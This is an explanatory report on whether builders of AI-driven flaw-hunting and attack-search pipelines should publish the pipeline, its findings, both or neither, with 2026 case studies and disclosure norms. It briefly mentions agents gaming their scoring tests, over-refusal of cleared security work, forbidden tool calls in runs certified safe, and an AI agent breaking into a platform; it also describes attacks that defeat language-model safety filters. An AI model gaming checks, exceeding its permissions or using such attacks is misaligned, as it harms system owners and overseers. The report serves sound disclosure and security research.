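# Publishing an automated research pipeline versus publishing what it finds

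## What is a research pipeline, and what are its findings?

An automated research pipeline is a workflow in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system proposes solutions to a problem, tests them, and uses the results to propose better ones, with a person setting the goal. A finding is something specific that the pipeline discovers, such as a faster program, a mathematical construction, a molecule or a software flaw. The approach first drew wide attention in mathematics, where Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve pipeline, introduced in 2025, was applied to more than fifty open problems. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve beat the previous record on about one in five of them.

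Other pipelines look for things that can do harm. An agent that searches for software flaws helps both the people who repair the software and intruders. Such research is dual-use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as having beneficial applications along with a potential for misuse. The builders of a dual-use pipeline have to decide what to publish, and they have several options because they can release almost any part of the pipeline without the rest.

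### The discovery loop

Suppose the maintainers of a free PDF viewer want to find the odd or damaged files that crash their program, so they can fix it. They write the goal in plain language as "find files that crash this program." They use a base model, a general-purpose language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, to propose such files.

A base model only turns text into more text. To open the viewer, save a file or keep a record of yesterday's attempts, it needs a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that let it act as an agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight). Many authors call the scaffold a harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides it into eight functions, including planning, memory, tools, permissions and output checking. The paper excludes the model's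 weights (the numbers set by training) and the agent's working environment from the harness. In the PDF case, the scaffold would start the agent on a sealed-off computer, give it the viewer's source code, let it run the viewer, and stop it when the budget ran out. The scaffold's design can matter a good deal. The paper cites a test of fifty programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, although the comparison did not hold computing power equal.

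The agent usually starts with a library of earlier work. Here, the maintainers might give it sample PDF files, reports of old crashes and the full history of changes to the source code.

The scoring test decides what counts as success. Crashes are convenient because a computer can recognise one without human judgment. In the notation of Farahbakhsh and colleagues, each candidate *x* receives a score *E*(*x*), higher being better, and the aim is to find a high-scoring candidate within a fixed number of evaluations. For the PDF viewer, *x* would be a file, and *E*(*x*) might be 0 if the file opens normally and 1 to 5 if the viewer crashes, depending on severity. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, grade crashes on a similar five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. AlphaEvolve users typically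 have to supply the test themselves, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). A poorly designed test can ruin the search, since the agent may learn to score well without solving the problem. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, found that more capable models did this more often, and they added a second agent to inspect each candidate.

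Ishibashi and colleagues describe the usual cycle in five stages. The scaffold picks a promising earlier candidate from a database, builds a prompt around it, sends the prompt to the model, runs the model's new version of the candidate through the scoring test, and stores that version with its score. The cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. For example, a PDF file that causes a minor crash becomes the starting point for files that might cause a worse one. In some newer designs, including that of Farahbakhsh and colleagues, the agent itself chooses which earlier attempts to revisit.

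A research pipeline can be small. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a pipeline for improving a small language model, has only three files that matter. One holds the code for data preparation and scoring, the agent edits the second, and a person writes instructions in the third. Each trial trains the model for five minutes, so an overnight run produces about a hundred trials and a log of what happened.

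The loop ends with a list of results that needs sorting. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran a search much like the PDF example. They gave the model Claude Opus 4.6 a simulated computer with the source code of open-source programs and ordinary testing tools. One target was GhostScript, which processes PDF files. The model first tried fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of random input and watching for crashes, and then tried reading through the code, but neither worked. It then searched the history of changes, found an old security fix, looked for similar places that the fix had missed, and wrote a file that crashed the program. Across all targets, the team confirmed more than 500 serious flaws. Software monitored the crashes, the model removed duplicates and ranked the rest, and human researchers checked the findings before reporting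 them.

### From a crash to an exploit

Many crashes are only a nuisance, but some reveal a flaw that an outsider could use to break into a system. An exploit is code or a procedure that does this. Turning a flaw into an exploit can be hard. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to find a flaw in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet. Their agent then spent two days failing to get past one of the system's defences, until a human expert supplied the missing idea. With a stronger model, the expert may be unnecessary, at least on some targets. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning.

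A zero-day is a software flaw that has no fix yet, usually because the software's maker doesn't know about it and so has had zero days to repair it. Researchers who find one commonly follow coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell whoever can fix the flaw, then publish after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC, an American centre that handles such reports, describes this as a process for reducing the adversary's advantage while the flaw is being repaired. If a vendor does not respond, the *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, may publish as early as 45 days after the first attempt at contact, whether or not a patch exists. In April 2026, Anthropic's researchers committed to publishing their withheld documents within 135 days of each report, provided the disclosure process had finished by then.

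### The parts, and what each one gives away

The makers of the PDF pipeline now hold eight things that they could publish separately.

| Part | What a reader can do with it at once | What the reader must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| The idea in prose | Understand the method and judge whether it is plausible | Skill and time to rebuild it, a model, computing power |
| The scaffold | Start a search, on this viewer or on another program | A model, computing power, and any prompts or scoring test that did not come with it |
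| The prompts | Give the same instructions to any capable agent | An agent, and a safe place to run it |
| The scoring test | Check whether a given file causes a crash, and how bad a one | Files to test |
| The library | Study past crashes and begin where the pipeline began | A way of producing new candidates |
| The run logs | See what failed, what nearly worked and where the search paid off | Skill to read them; a model to continue the search |
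| The base model | Attempt this task and a great many others | A goal, a scaffold, and either hardware or paid access |
| The findings | Crash an unrepaired viewer, or repair it | Almost nothing for the crash; more skill or another agent for an exploit or a fix |

A prose description of AlphaEvolve's method was enough for skilled readers to build a working scaffold. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as closed-source and lists several open projects that followed it. Sharma (2025), in *OpenEvolve*, describes using one of these, an unofficial rebuild, to replicate one of Google's experiments, the packing of 26 circles into a square.

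Sometimes a scaffold is so simple that describing it is nearly the same as releasing it. The April 2026 account of Claude Mythos Preview explains in a few paragraphs how the search for security flaws worked. The model first ranks the source files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain a flaw, so that many agents can work on different files, starting with the most likely. Each agent runs in a container cut off from the internet, with a prompt that amounts to a request to find a security flaw. A final agent then judges whether each report is real and interesting. The team published this method but withheld the details of unrepaired flaws, which made up more than 99% of what it had found, and Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners and open-source developers. Keeping the scaffold's code secret as well would have protected very little, because the model and the list of flaws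 were much harder to obtain.

Computing power was a smaller but real obstacle. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost Anthropic just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. These two figures give a rough idea of what run logs might be worth, because someone who had the logs as well as the scaffold could go straight to the part of the program where the search succeeded instead of paying for the whole search.

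Logs can also reveal results that the original reports left out. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) propose in *Rollout Cards* that researchers publish the full record of an agent's run: its task, its actions, the files it made, the timing and the failures. They re-analysed four partial public releases without running any agent again and found unreported results in them. In one set of safety tests, about a fifth of the responses certified as safe had made forbidden tool calls. Their scheme allows researchers to publish redacted or restricted versions of a log. Researchers still publish logs much less often than code. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

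The base model often belongs to someone other than the pipeline's author. Karpathy's pipeline, for example, doesn't include a model, and users connect whichever commercial agent they have. If a company provides the model as a service, it can watch for misuse and refuse customers. No company has that control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts it, use and modify it "in unrestricted ways". The model can also be replaced. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) points out that users can often change the model in a hacking agent after the agent's release, so the agent may become more capable without its author's involvement or consent.

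### Cases that blur the line

A file that crashes one PDF viewer is plainly a finding, but other discoveries are harder to classify. The pipeline in *Claudini* (2026) searched for algorithms that attack language models, and each algorithm it found can itself produce new attacks, including on models that were not part of the search. Meta-Harness, which Ishibashi and his co-authors discuss, keeps the model fixed and searches for better harnesses, so its findings are scaffolds. The best one beat the leading hand-made design by 7.7 percentage points on a text-sorting task.

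A pipeline can also come to include what it discovers. In the system of Farahbakhsh and colleagues, the agent starts with two empty folders, one for tools and one for skills, which are written advice on how to search. The agent writes tools as it works, a second agent can distil the record of each session into skills, and later sessions can use both. Publishing the code with filled folders therefore also publishes some of what the pipeline has discovered, but a short announcement might say "releasing the pipeline" whether the folders are filled or empty.

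Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, can also contain findings. Anthropic took already repaired flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser and tested how often models could turn them into exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test used the findings of one search to score another. If a developer published a benchmark like this with the working exploits included, readers would get both a scoring test and a set of findings. Metasploit, a hacking toolkit much older than language models, likewise combines a collection of exploits with the software for delivering them.

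Run logs also mix method with findings. By the time Anthropic had validated and submitted its first Firefox flaw, the model had produced fifty more unique crashing inputs. A log released then to document the method would have contained all fifty.

One way to sort such cases is by what the artifact does on a target its makers never tried. A PDF file that crashes one viewer probably does nothing to another. An attack algorithm or a scaffold may well produce something new there, so for publication purposes it counts as a pipeline, whatever its makers call it. The test also shows where coordinated disclosure applies. Happe and colleagues observe that someone who writes an exploit for one flaw can warn the affected party and wait for a patch. This is hardly possible for a general agent, because it is not aimed at any particular flaw. Some cases remain mixed, and a benchmark or a log may need to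 be divided before anyone can decide whether to publish it.

### The question of publication

This report is about what changes when the makers of a flaw-hunting pipeline release one part of their research and withhold another. It assumes that the run is over and that they hold all the parts, including the scaffold, the logs and the list of flaws. Whether to build such a pipeline in the first place is a separate dispute.

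The change that matters is uplift, meaning what a release lets someone do beyond what they could already do. Uplift depends on who the reader is and what they already have. The crashing file is immediately useful to both the maintainers and an unskilled attacker, but it loses most of its value to the attacker as users install the repair. The scaffold is useless to someone without a model. It may save someone who has one a week of work or only ten minutes, and it will still run on other programs after the viewer is safe. The eight parts can be released in 256 combinations, but the main choice is among four: the scaffold with the findings, the scaffold alone, the findings alone, or neither.

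## What do AI researchers publish, and on what grounds?

AI researchers argued about what to publish long before they had agents that could find software flaws. The first disputes were about base models, and several of the reasons people gave then appear again in papers from 2026.

### From GPT-2 to the first hacking agents

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose output could pass for human writing over short stretches. The company published a paper about the method but released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use them to produce fake news, spam or abuse in bulk. It released two larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

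By then, a copy of the full model was already online. Two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained it from the published description with about $50,000 worth of computing and released it in August 2019. Withholding the model had delayed its public availability by about six months. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger, while its defenders answered that even a short delay gave other researchers time to study misuse and build detectors.

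The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, tried to turn such episodes into general advice. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), it asked researchers to discuss the likely harmful consequences of their work in the paper itself. It asked research leaders to raise these consequences early in a project, and conferences and journals to consider them in peer review, with a separate process for unusually risky papers. The advice covers how to think through a release but leaves open which parts of a project to publish.

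That gap mattered more once language models could use tools. In *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), Happe, Kaplan and Cito tested whether models could gain administrator rights on a Linux computer, and they released the test machines, the prototype agent and the logs of its runs. They argued that criminals were already using language models, so secrecy could no longer contain the threat, and that defenders could study the logs to learn how a model's attacks differ from a person's. They also thought the immediate danger was small, because models that ran on a user's own computer weren't good enough for the task, and the hosted models that seemed capable were costly and had filters, although users could get round the filters.

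The argument that a tool is too weak to do harm can justify its release only for a short time, because the code stays public while the models improve. In their 2026 paper on the ethics of hacking agents, Happe and colleagues write that researchers in the field have often defended a release by saying that the prototype works too poorly for real attacks. They concede that recent progress has weakened that defence.

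Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) also withheld part of their work, the prompt for the agent they tested in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They gave the agent 15 known flaws called one-days, which are already public but still unrepaired on some systems. Using GPT-4, the agent exploited 87% of the flaws when given their public descriptions and 7% without them. The prompt ran to 1,056 tokens, or perhaps 800 words. The group gave ethical reasons for withholding it, and OpenAI, which they had told about the results, had asked them not to make it public. Anyone who wanted the prompt could write to them.

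Withholding the prompt probably did not protect much. Fang and colleagues described it as detailed, with instructions to be creative, keep going and try different approaches. They also named the agent framework, listed the tools and said the whole agent took 91 lines of code, so a reader could have written a substitute prompt. GPT-4 was much harder to replace, because the other nine models tested exploited none of the flaws, and OpenAI controlled access to it. The agent also needed descriptions of the flaws, which were already in a public catalogue.

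### Five releases from 2026

By 2026 agents were good enough that the code behind a paper could be a serious attack tool. Five projects from that year show how differently their makers decided what to publish.

*Claudini*, the search for algorithms that attack language models, appeared in March. Its team came from research institutes in Tübingen and London and from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In July, *Mako* (Narisetty and Kore, 2026) described an agent that breaks into websites and adds new tools to its collection when it fails. Narisetty and Kore built the agent at LaunchSafe, a security company, and tested it on the XBOW benchmark, a public set of 104 deliberately vulnerable websites. Each site hides a secret string that an agent can reach only by breaking in. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) tested ordinary coding agents on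 the same 104 sites to see how much specialised attack software adds.

*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how well agents find flaws in 13 real Android apps. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, also from September 2026, is about NeuroSploit, an open-source harness for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points.

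| Work | Released | Withheld | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Claudini* | The attack algorithms it found, the evaluation code, the instructions that drive the search | Little beyond instructions for the team's own computing cluster | The weaknesses exist anyway, and the scope for high-risk misuse is limited |
| Narisetty and Kore | The architecture, the scores on each test site, case studies in outline | The agent, its tools, its exploits and the software that improves it | Release would help attackers more than defenders |
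| Zhang and colleagues | The test harness, the 13 app set-ups, 495 security checks, five flaws that were already public | The agents' exploits, the run logs, and the other flaws until fixes ship | The withheld parts would give attackers working exploits |
| Dhakal and colleagues | The harness, prompts and settings, results of 1,456 attempts, two redacted logs | The full logs | They contain attack code that nobody needs in order to reproduce the results |
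| *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* | The harness and a record of its runs | Exploits for unrepaired flaws in other people's software | Built-in permission checks and audit records limit misuse |

*Claudini*, in the first row, released the instructions that drive its search as well as its findings, although its introduction lists only the attacks and the evaluation code. The instructions are in the code release and are reproduced in an appendix. They are short, and they take the agent through the usual cycle of proposing a candidate, testing it and recording the result. Anyone with a commercial coding agent and a few powerful graphics processors can take up the search. The team used five processors and a $200 subscription.

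The instructions also point the agent to a folder that holds both the older attacks and the newly discovered ones, so a new user starts roughly where the team stopped. One of the team's experiments suggests that this is a large advantage. An agent that started with a full library of 33 earlier attacks reduced its error score to 0.12, while one that started with a single attack and an internet connection got no lower than 2.12.

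### Publishing both

The best argument for releasing everything is that people who build defences need it to test their work. They have to attack a defence to learn whether it works, and a fixed list of old attacks makes it look stronger than it is. *Claudini* tested its algorithms on a model specially trained to resist instructions planted in a document. The best earlier automated attack succeeded 82% of the time, and the best new one succeeded every time. Someone who had tested the model with only the old methods would have believed that it stopped nearly one attack in five. The developer of the next defence will need attacks fitted to that defence, and so has a reason to want the search itself as well as its results. *Claudini* argues that no one should take a claim of robustness seriously unless the defence has survived a search of this kind.

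*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) also argues for an open agent partly on grounds of cost. It says that human testers are expensive and can't work continuously, and that the closed commercial agents are out of reach for many organisations, which could use an open agent to test their own systems. The paper adds that the extra risk is small because similar tools are already public and new ones are easy to make, that regulators need evidence about what such agents can do, and that other scientists should be able to reproduce the work.

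The *Claudini* team has reasonable but limited grounds for thinking misuse unlikely. Its algorithms need access to the target model's internal calculations, so they don't work directly on a model that a company keeps on its own servers. They do work on open-weight models, but anyone who has downloaded one has other ways to remove its safety training. The weaknesses predate the paper, and the team believes that not publishing would only help attackers who would have found them anyway.

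This last argument comes from ordinary software security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a repair. In 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe questioned whether it applies to AI, where flaws may be much harder to repair. No one can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and retraining a model against one attack may leave it open to the next. The *Claudini* experiments included an open-weight safety filter from OpenAI, meant to screen messages sent to another model. On a set of dangerous requests, the new attacks got up to 80% past the filter, while the older ones got less than half past it.

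All the reasons the team gives for publishing concern the attacks it found. The attacks are only moderately stronger than earlier ones, they need access to the model's internals, and they exploit weaknesses that already existed. These reasons may justify publishing the attacks, but they don't address the risk of publishing the pipeline that found them. The team calls its results a lower bound on what research agents can do, so by its own account a better agent may produce stronger attacks from the same instructions.

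### Publishing the pipeline without its findings

Zhang and colleagues did handle their benchmark separately from the flaws it uncovered. They found 23 previously unreported flaws while building and running it. In Home Assistant, which controls locks and lights, any other app on the phone could supply a false location. Because Home Assistant can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home, a false location could unlock the house. The group reported all 23 flaws to the apps' maintainers, who had confirmed 12 by the time of the paper, fixing seven and acknowledging the other five.

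Holding back findings about flaws like these is ordinary coordinated disclosure. Other researchers can use the harness without the exploits, and until a flaw is fixed, its exploit is more useful to attackers than to anyone else. The group plans to add each remaining flaw to the public benchmark as its fix ships, so the withholding is temporary.

The harness also has a defensive use. Zhang and colleagues note that maintainers are getting more vulnerability reports than they can handle, many of them written with AI, and that some bug-bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws, have suspended payments. Each of their 495 checks tests a rule that an app should obey, such as that an account may not read someone else's file. A maintainer can run the exploit that came with a report and see whether it breaks any rule. The checks don't depend on a particular flaw, so they can catch attacks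 that no one had thought of when the checks were written.

But for the same reason, an attacker can use the harness to recover what the group withheld. The agents in the study were commercial or open-source products, and each run lasted at most two hours. Three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. If one of these flaws is still unrepaired, a person who downloads the harness and runs an agent a few times has a good chance of finding it again, and the checks will confirm that the exploit works. Withholding exploits therefore protects flaws that agents rarely find far better than flaws they find often. Without the harness, an attacker could still point an agent at these open-source apps, but would have to set up the servers and test accounts and work out what counted as success.

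The model's provider may still block some of the work. Two of the five agents in the study ran on Anthropic's models, which refused in 25% and 42% of their runs, even though Anthropic had given the researchers special clearance for security work. The researchers saw no refusals in the available records of the other three agents.

Dhakal and colleagues targeted practice sites with no real users and discovered no new flaws, so they had no vendor to warn and no fix to wait for. They still withheld the full logs, which would have amounted to a large collection of attack code. *LLMs as Hackers*, by contrast, released its logs to help defenders recognise an attack.

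Out of caution, Dhakal and colleagues published only two redacted logs from 1,456 attempts, far too few for other researchers to analyse the failures. Their own paper recommends that future studies publish enough logs from each challenge to make this possible. They did publish their prompts, which Fang's group had withheld, and the results suggest there was little reason to withhold them. With either of the two security-specific prompts they tried, the coding agent solved fewer challenges and cost more to run than with its ordinary settings.

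The developer of NeuroSploit relies instead on safeguards built into the harness, which checks that the user has permission to test a target and keeps records that are hard to alter without leaving a trace. These features help an honest tester stay within the rules and prove it afterwards. They protect much less against criminals because the code is open source and, as Happe and colleagues observe, publishing a tool's internals shows malicious users how to remove its safeguards.

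### Publishing findings from a closed pipeline

Conversely, Google and Anthropic publish what their searches with AlphaEvolve and Claude Mythos Preview found, immediately or after disclosure, but withhold an essential part of each pipeline.

This pattern has considerable advantages for software flaws. Publishing a flaw after it is repaired, while keeping the pipeline private, lets users benefit from the search without giving attackers the means to run their own. Readers can also check many findings without trusting the company that produced them. They can run a file that is supposed to crash a program and see whether it does, or put a mathematical construction through a proof checker.

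When a pipeline is closed, readers cannot use it to search for flaws themselves. Its owner decides whose software it examines, and if the owner overlooks a small project, an attacker may be the first to find a flaw in it. Happe and colleagues give an example of how depending on a gatekeeper can go wrong. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face wanted to investigate with one of Anthropic's models, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so the company switched to an open-weight model.

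The pattern also only works if someone can make a repair. It would have helped little with *Claudini*, whose findings are themselves tools for producing new attacks.

### Publishing neither

Narisetty and Kore say they planned to release everything, including the tools and the steps that solved each challenge, because openness is how security research earns trust. They changed their minds when they saw that their agent had recovered the secret string from all 104 sites, often with a single decisive action, at an average cost of less than five dollars a site.

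They argue that most of the web is safe because breaking in takes skilled people to find a weakness, build an attack on it and check that the attack worked, even though the types of weakness are well known. A tool that does all of this cheaply would remove the main protection that ordinary websites have. If this is right, withholding only the exploits would achieve little, since the tools could make more, and withholding only the tools would leave readers with a set of worked examples. It also makes sense that they did not treat this as a case for coordinated disclosure, because the flaws were in practice sites, which are vulnerable on purpose, and no vendor was going to repair them.

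The agent's perfect score on the practice sites doesn't establish that it could break into ordinary websites across the internet, which the case for secrecy requires. Its makers built or improved about 50 of its roughly 180 tools during the same campaign in which it was solving the sites' challenges. In their limitations section, Narisetty and Kore acknowledge that some of the tools contain knowledge specific to those sites, and they leave the agent's performance on unfamiliar applications to future work.

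It is also unclear how much the secrecy prevents. The paper's comparison includes rival agents that have public repositories and solved 100 or 101 of the same 104 sites. One of those projects also publishes records of how its agent solved them.

Outsiders also can't check the result, because the software and the full records are private. The testing method was sensible, since every run used a fresh random string that the agent couldn't have memorised, and the software checked for that string in the website's actual response. But readers have to trust that the makers followed this method. The makers themselves can't tell exactly which of their two Google models did which part of the work, because they didn't log it.

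LaunchSafe also has a commercial interest in secrecy. It sells security testing, and Narisetty and Kore describe the agent as the company's proprietary core technology, so secrecy protects the product from competitors as well as websites from criminals. This doesn't make the safety argument wrong, and if they really did plan an open release, that counts in favour of their sincerity. The terms of access are less reassuring. Qualified partners and investors may examine the system privately after signing a confidentiality agreement. If misuse were the only concern, independent security researchers or government testers would probably come before investors.

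Researchers also have self-interested reasons to be open. Releasing code helps academic careers, because other people cite and build on code they can use. Happe and colleagues describe researchers in this field as working on small budgets, under strong pressure to publish, and producing parts that others assemble into larger tools. Happe and Cito have themselves published hacking agents. The developer of NeuroSploit declares a competing interest as the maker of the software under study. Benchmark creators such as Zhang and colleagues benefit more if many people run their benchmark.

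For this reason, a safety argument is most convincing when the author gives something up by acting on it. Zhang's group and Dhakal's group both gave up some reproducibility, which academic reviewers value, when they withheld their logs. LaunchSafe gave up less, because a company with a product to sell has reason to keep its code private anyway.

### What conferences require

Conferences also influence what researchers release, because they can refuse a paper. The USENIX Security Symposium, a leading venue for work on hacking agents, has rules that strongly favor release. For the 2026 meeting, USENIX required authors to make their artifacts (the code, data and other materials behind a paper) available during review, or to explain in an appendix on open science why they could not.

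USENIX lists licence restrictions, confidentiality agreements and ethical concerns as acceptable reasons for withholding material, and gives zero-day exploits as an example of what authors might properly withhold. It still expects them to share the rest, such as source code, "publicly and permanently", and it rejects papers that hold materials back without a satisfactory reason. In practice, this makes publishing the pipeline without its findings the normal choice for a paper on automated hacking. Authors who want to withhold the pipeline as well may be able to do so on ethical grounds, but they must justify it.

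The requirement that releases be permanent suits datasets better than scaffolds, because a stronger model can later make one dangerous, and the scaffold's authors can't then take it back.

The 2026 rules did ask for an account of possible harm. Final papers had to include an ethics appendix with either what USENIX calls a stakeholder-based analysis, which considers the groups the research might affect, or a justification for another approach. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) gives the reason that publishing a tool, method or vulnerability can itself help malicious people, and that researchers often give this too little thought. According to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026* notice, authors could also ask the organisers to hold a paper back until the conference opened on August 12, which gives vendors more time to fix any unrepaired flaw.

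Another large security conference, CCS, adopted the same ethics policy for 2026. Under its template, approval from a university ethics board is neither strictly necessary nor always enough, and authors must reason about the ethics of the work themselves. This is sensible for research on hacking agents, because ethics boards mostly deal with experiments on people, and an agent attacking a practice website involves no people.

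USENIX Security has moved further towards openness for 2027. Its call for papers, issued in July 2026, still requires an appendix on open science but only recommends one on ethics. Reviewers will continue to judge the ethics of the research and its implications, and USENIX says the organisers may reject a paper on those grounds. Even so, authors now have to give written reasons only for keeping something secret, not for making it public.

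The main machine-learning conferences have asked for less on both counts. In its 2025 checklist, NeurIPS asked authors whether they had described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. It encouraged them to share code, but told reviewers not to reject a paper for lacking it unless the code was central to the contribution. ICML required an impact statement the same year, but for most papers it accepted a stock sentence saying that the work had no consequences that needed special discussion. A paper like *Claudini*, which is about attacks on language models, could go to either kind of conference, and its authors would have to answer quite different questions depending on which they chose.

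Happe and colleagues want all such venues to require authors to submit a structured dual-use assessment alongside their account of methods. The assessment would cover how much the work helps defenders compared with attackers, what safeguards it has, whether the authors could reverse the release, and how easily other people could use the tool. They take the idea from the life sciences, where rules on dual-use research have developed in the same direction.

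Happe and colleagues also say that researchers who publish a scaffold should state which actions it blocks, which ones it can't prevent because the model is unpredictable, and what might happen if someone modified it. The researchers should also test it with at least two models, so that readers can distinguish the scaffold's contribution from the model's. For the most dangerous capabilities, such as an agent that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own, Happe and colleagues suggest that an institutional review board should consider the risk before publication.

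An assessment of this kind would have improved several of the 2026 papers. The question about reversibility would have highlighted that researchers can release a withheld flaw later but cannot recall a search loop once it is public. The question about ease of use would have required the *Claudini* team to discuss its instructions separately from its attacks. It would also have put some pressure on LaunchSafe to show that its agent worked on unfamiliar websites before claiming that the agent was too dangerous to share.

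An obvious weakness of the proposal is that authors would be assessing their own work while hoping to have it accepted. Reviewers could challenge a bad assessment, but conferences are short of the time and expertise this would take. The proposal would also miss a large share of releases, because a company can post a paper on its own website and a programmer can put a hacking agent online without writing a paper.

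## Why might a pipeline and its findings be dangerous in different ways?

A dual-use assessment like the one Happe and colleagues want from authors has to explain how a release leads to harm. Two older works help, one on the forms that dangerous knowledge takes and the other on who can use it. Both predate research agents, and they need some adapting to apply to software that does its own searching.

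### Kinds of information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form of the information, and four of his forms are relevant here.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a nuclear weapon. The crashing PDF file and the working exploit are data hazards, as are most findings.

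An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Showing that something can be done may have the same effect, even when the findings are harmless, because others learn that the effort is worthwhile. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic published both. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, notes that the company also described the research process but did not release the model. Rival laboratories couldn't use the model, but they learned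 that a language model could do this kind of mathematics.

An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent possibility, even one that is already public. Run logs carry this risk because they show where a search succeeded. A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate, such as a firm's way of organising its work. A scaffold with its prompts best fits this category because it shows how to organise a search, and most of that method applies to other targets, although the code is also data in the ordinary sense.

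Bostrom's explanation of attention hazards is that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a "vast search task" in choosing among them, and information is dangerous partly because it narrows the search. This suggests that pipelines are new because they carry out the search themselves. Users don't have to understand the code or even read it, so it is a little odd to treat it as information. A reviewer who asks only what a reader would learn from the code will therefore underrate the danger. Karpathy's three-file pipeline, for example, would teach an expert very little but still runs a hundred trials overnight.

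Secrecy can create an attention hazard too, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. In November 2026, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a new attack on some post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to survive quantum computers. A cryptographer whom the company had briefed posted a hash of the paper's title. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which lets people check a guess at the text without revealing it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that someone then had two AI models guess plausible titles until one matched. This was a very small pipeline with the hash as its scoring test, and the title it found named the mathematical problems that the attack solved. The attack needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, and Aaronson could not see why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once the rumours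 started.

### Who gains from a disclosure?

Bostrom catalogues hazards and deliberately doesn't weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to do part of that weighing by asking whether a disclosure helps attackers more than defenders. They set aside its other benefits, such as economic growth and scientific progress.

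How much attackers gain from a publication depends on what they would have known without it, since they might discover the same thing independently or hear of it from other attackers. It also depends on whether they can use what they read, and how much money and further knowledge they would need. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a difficult paper but not so expert that they don't need it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone".

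Some releases help a wider range of people than others. Finished exploit code helps even people with hardly any skill, known as script kiddies. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have reached helps even most other experts. Shevlane and Dafoe expect the insight in an AI paper to matter most to strong attackers who couldn't quite have reached it, and the code to matter more to weaker ones, since strong attackers could rebuild it from the paper. A model's weights help people who can't afford to train their own. By this reasoning, a hacking scaffold offers little to an expert, who can write a substitute, or to someone without access to a capable model. The group in between, whom the scaffold does help, grows as models become easier to direct.

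Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already knew of the problem, how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. They also point out that attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge. Grover, a 2019 model that generated fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it, came with a detector. When its creators used the detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining articles were harder to catch, at least until they retrained the detector on many of them. A pipeline that used a detector as its scoring test could be used to produce such articles deliberately.

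These questions give good reasons to publish ordinary software flaws after warning the vendor. A patch often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and installs itself over the internet, and attackers may well have found the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe complain that AI researchers adopted the same conclusion without checking that the reasons applied to AI. They cite Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, who first criticised OpenAI for delaying GPT-2, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. He later defended the immediate release of his own team's model by arguing that the dangers were a reason for openness, as in security research.

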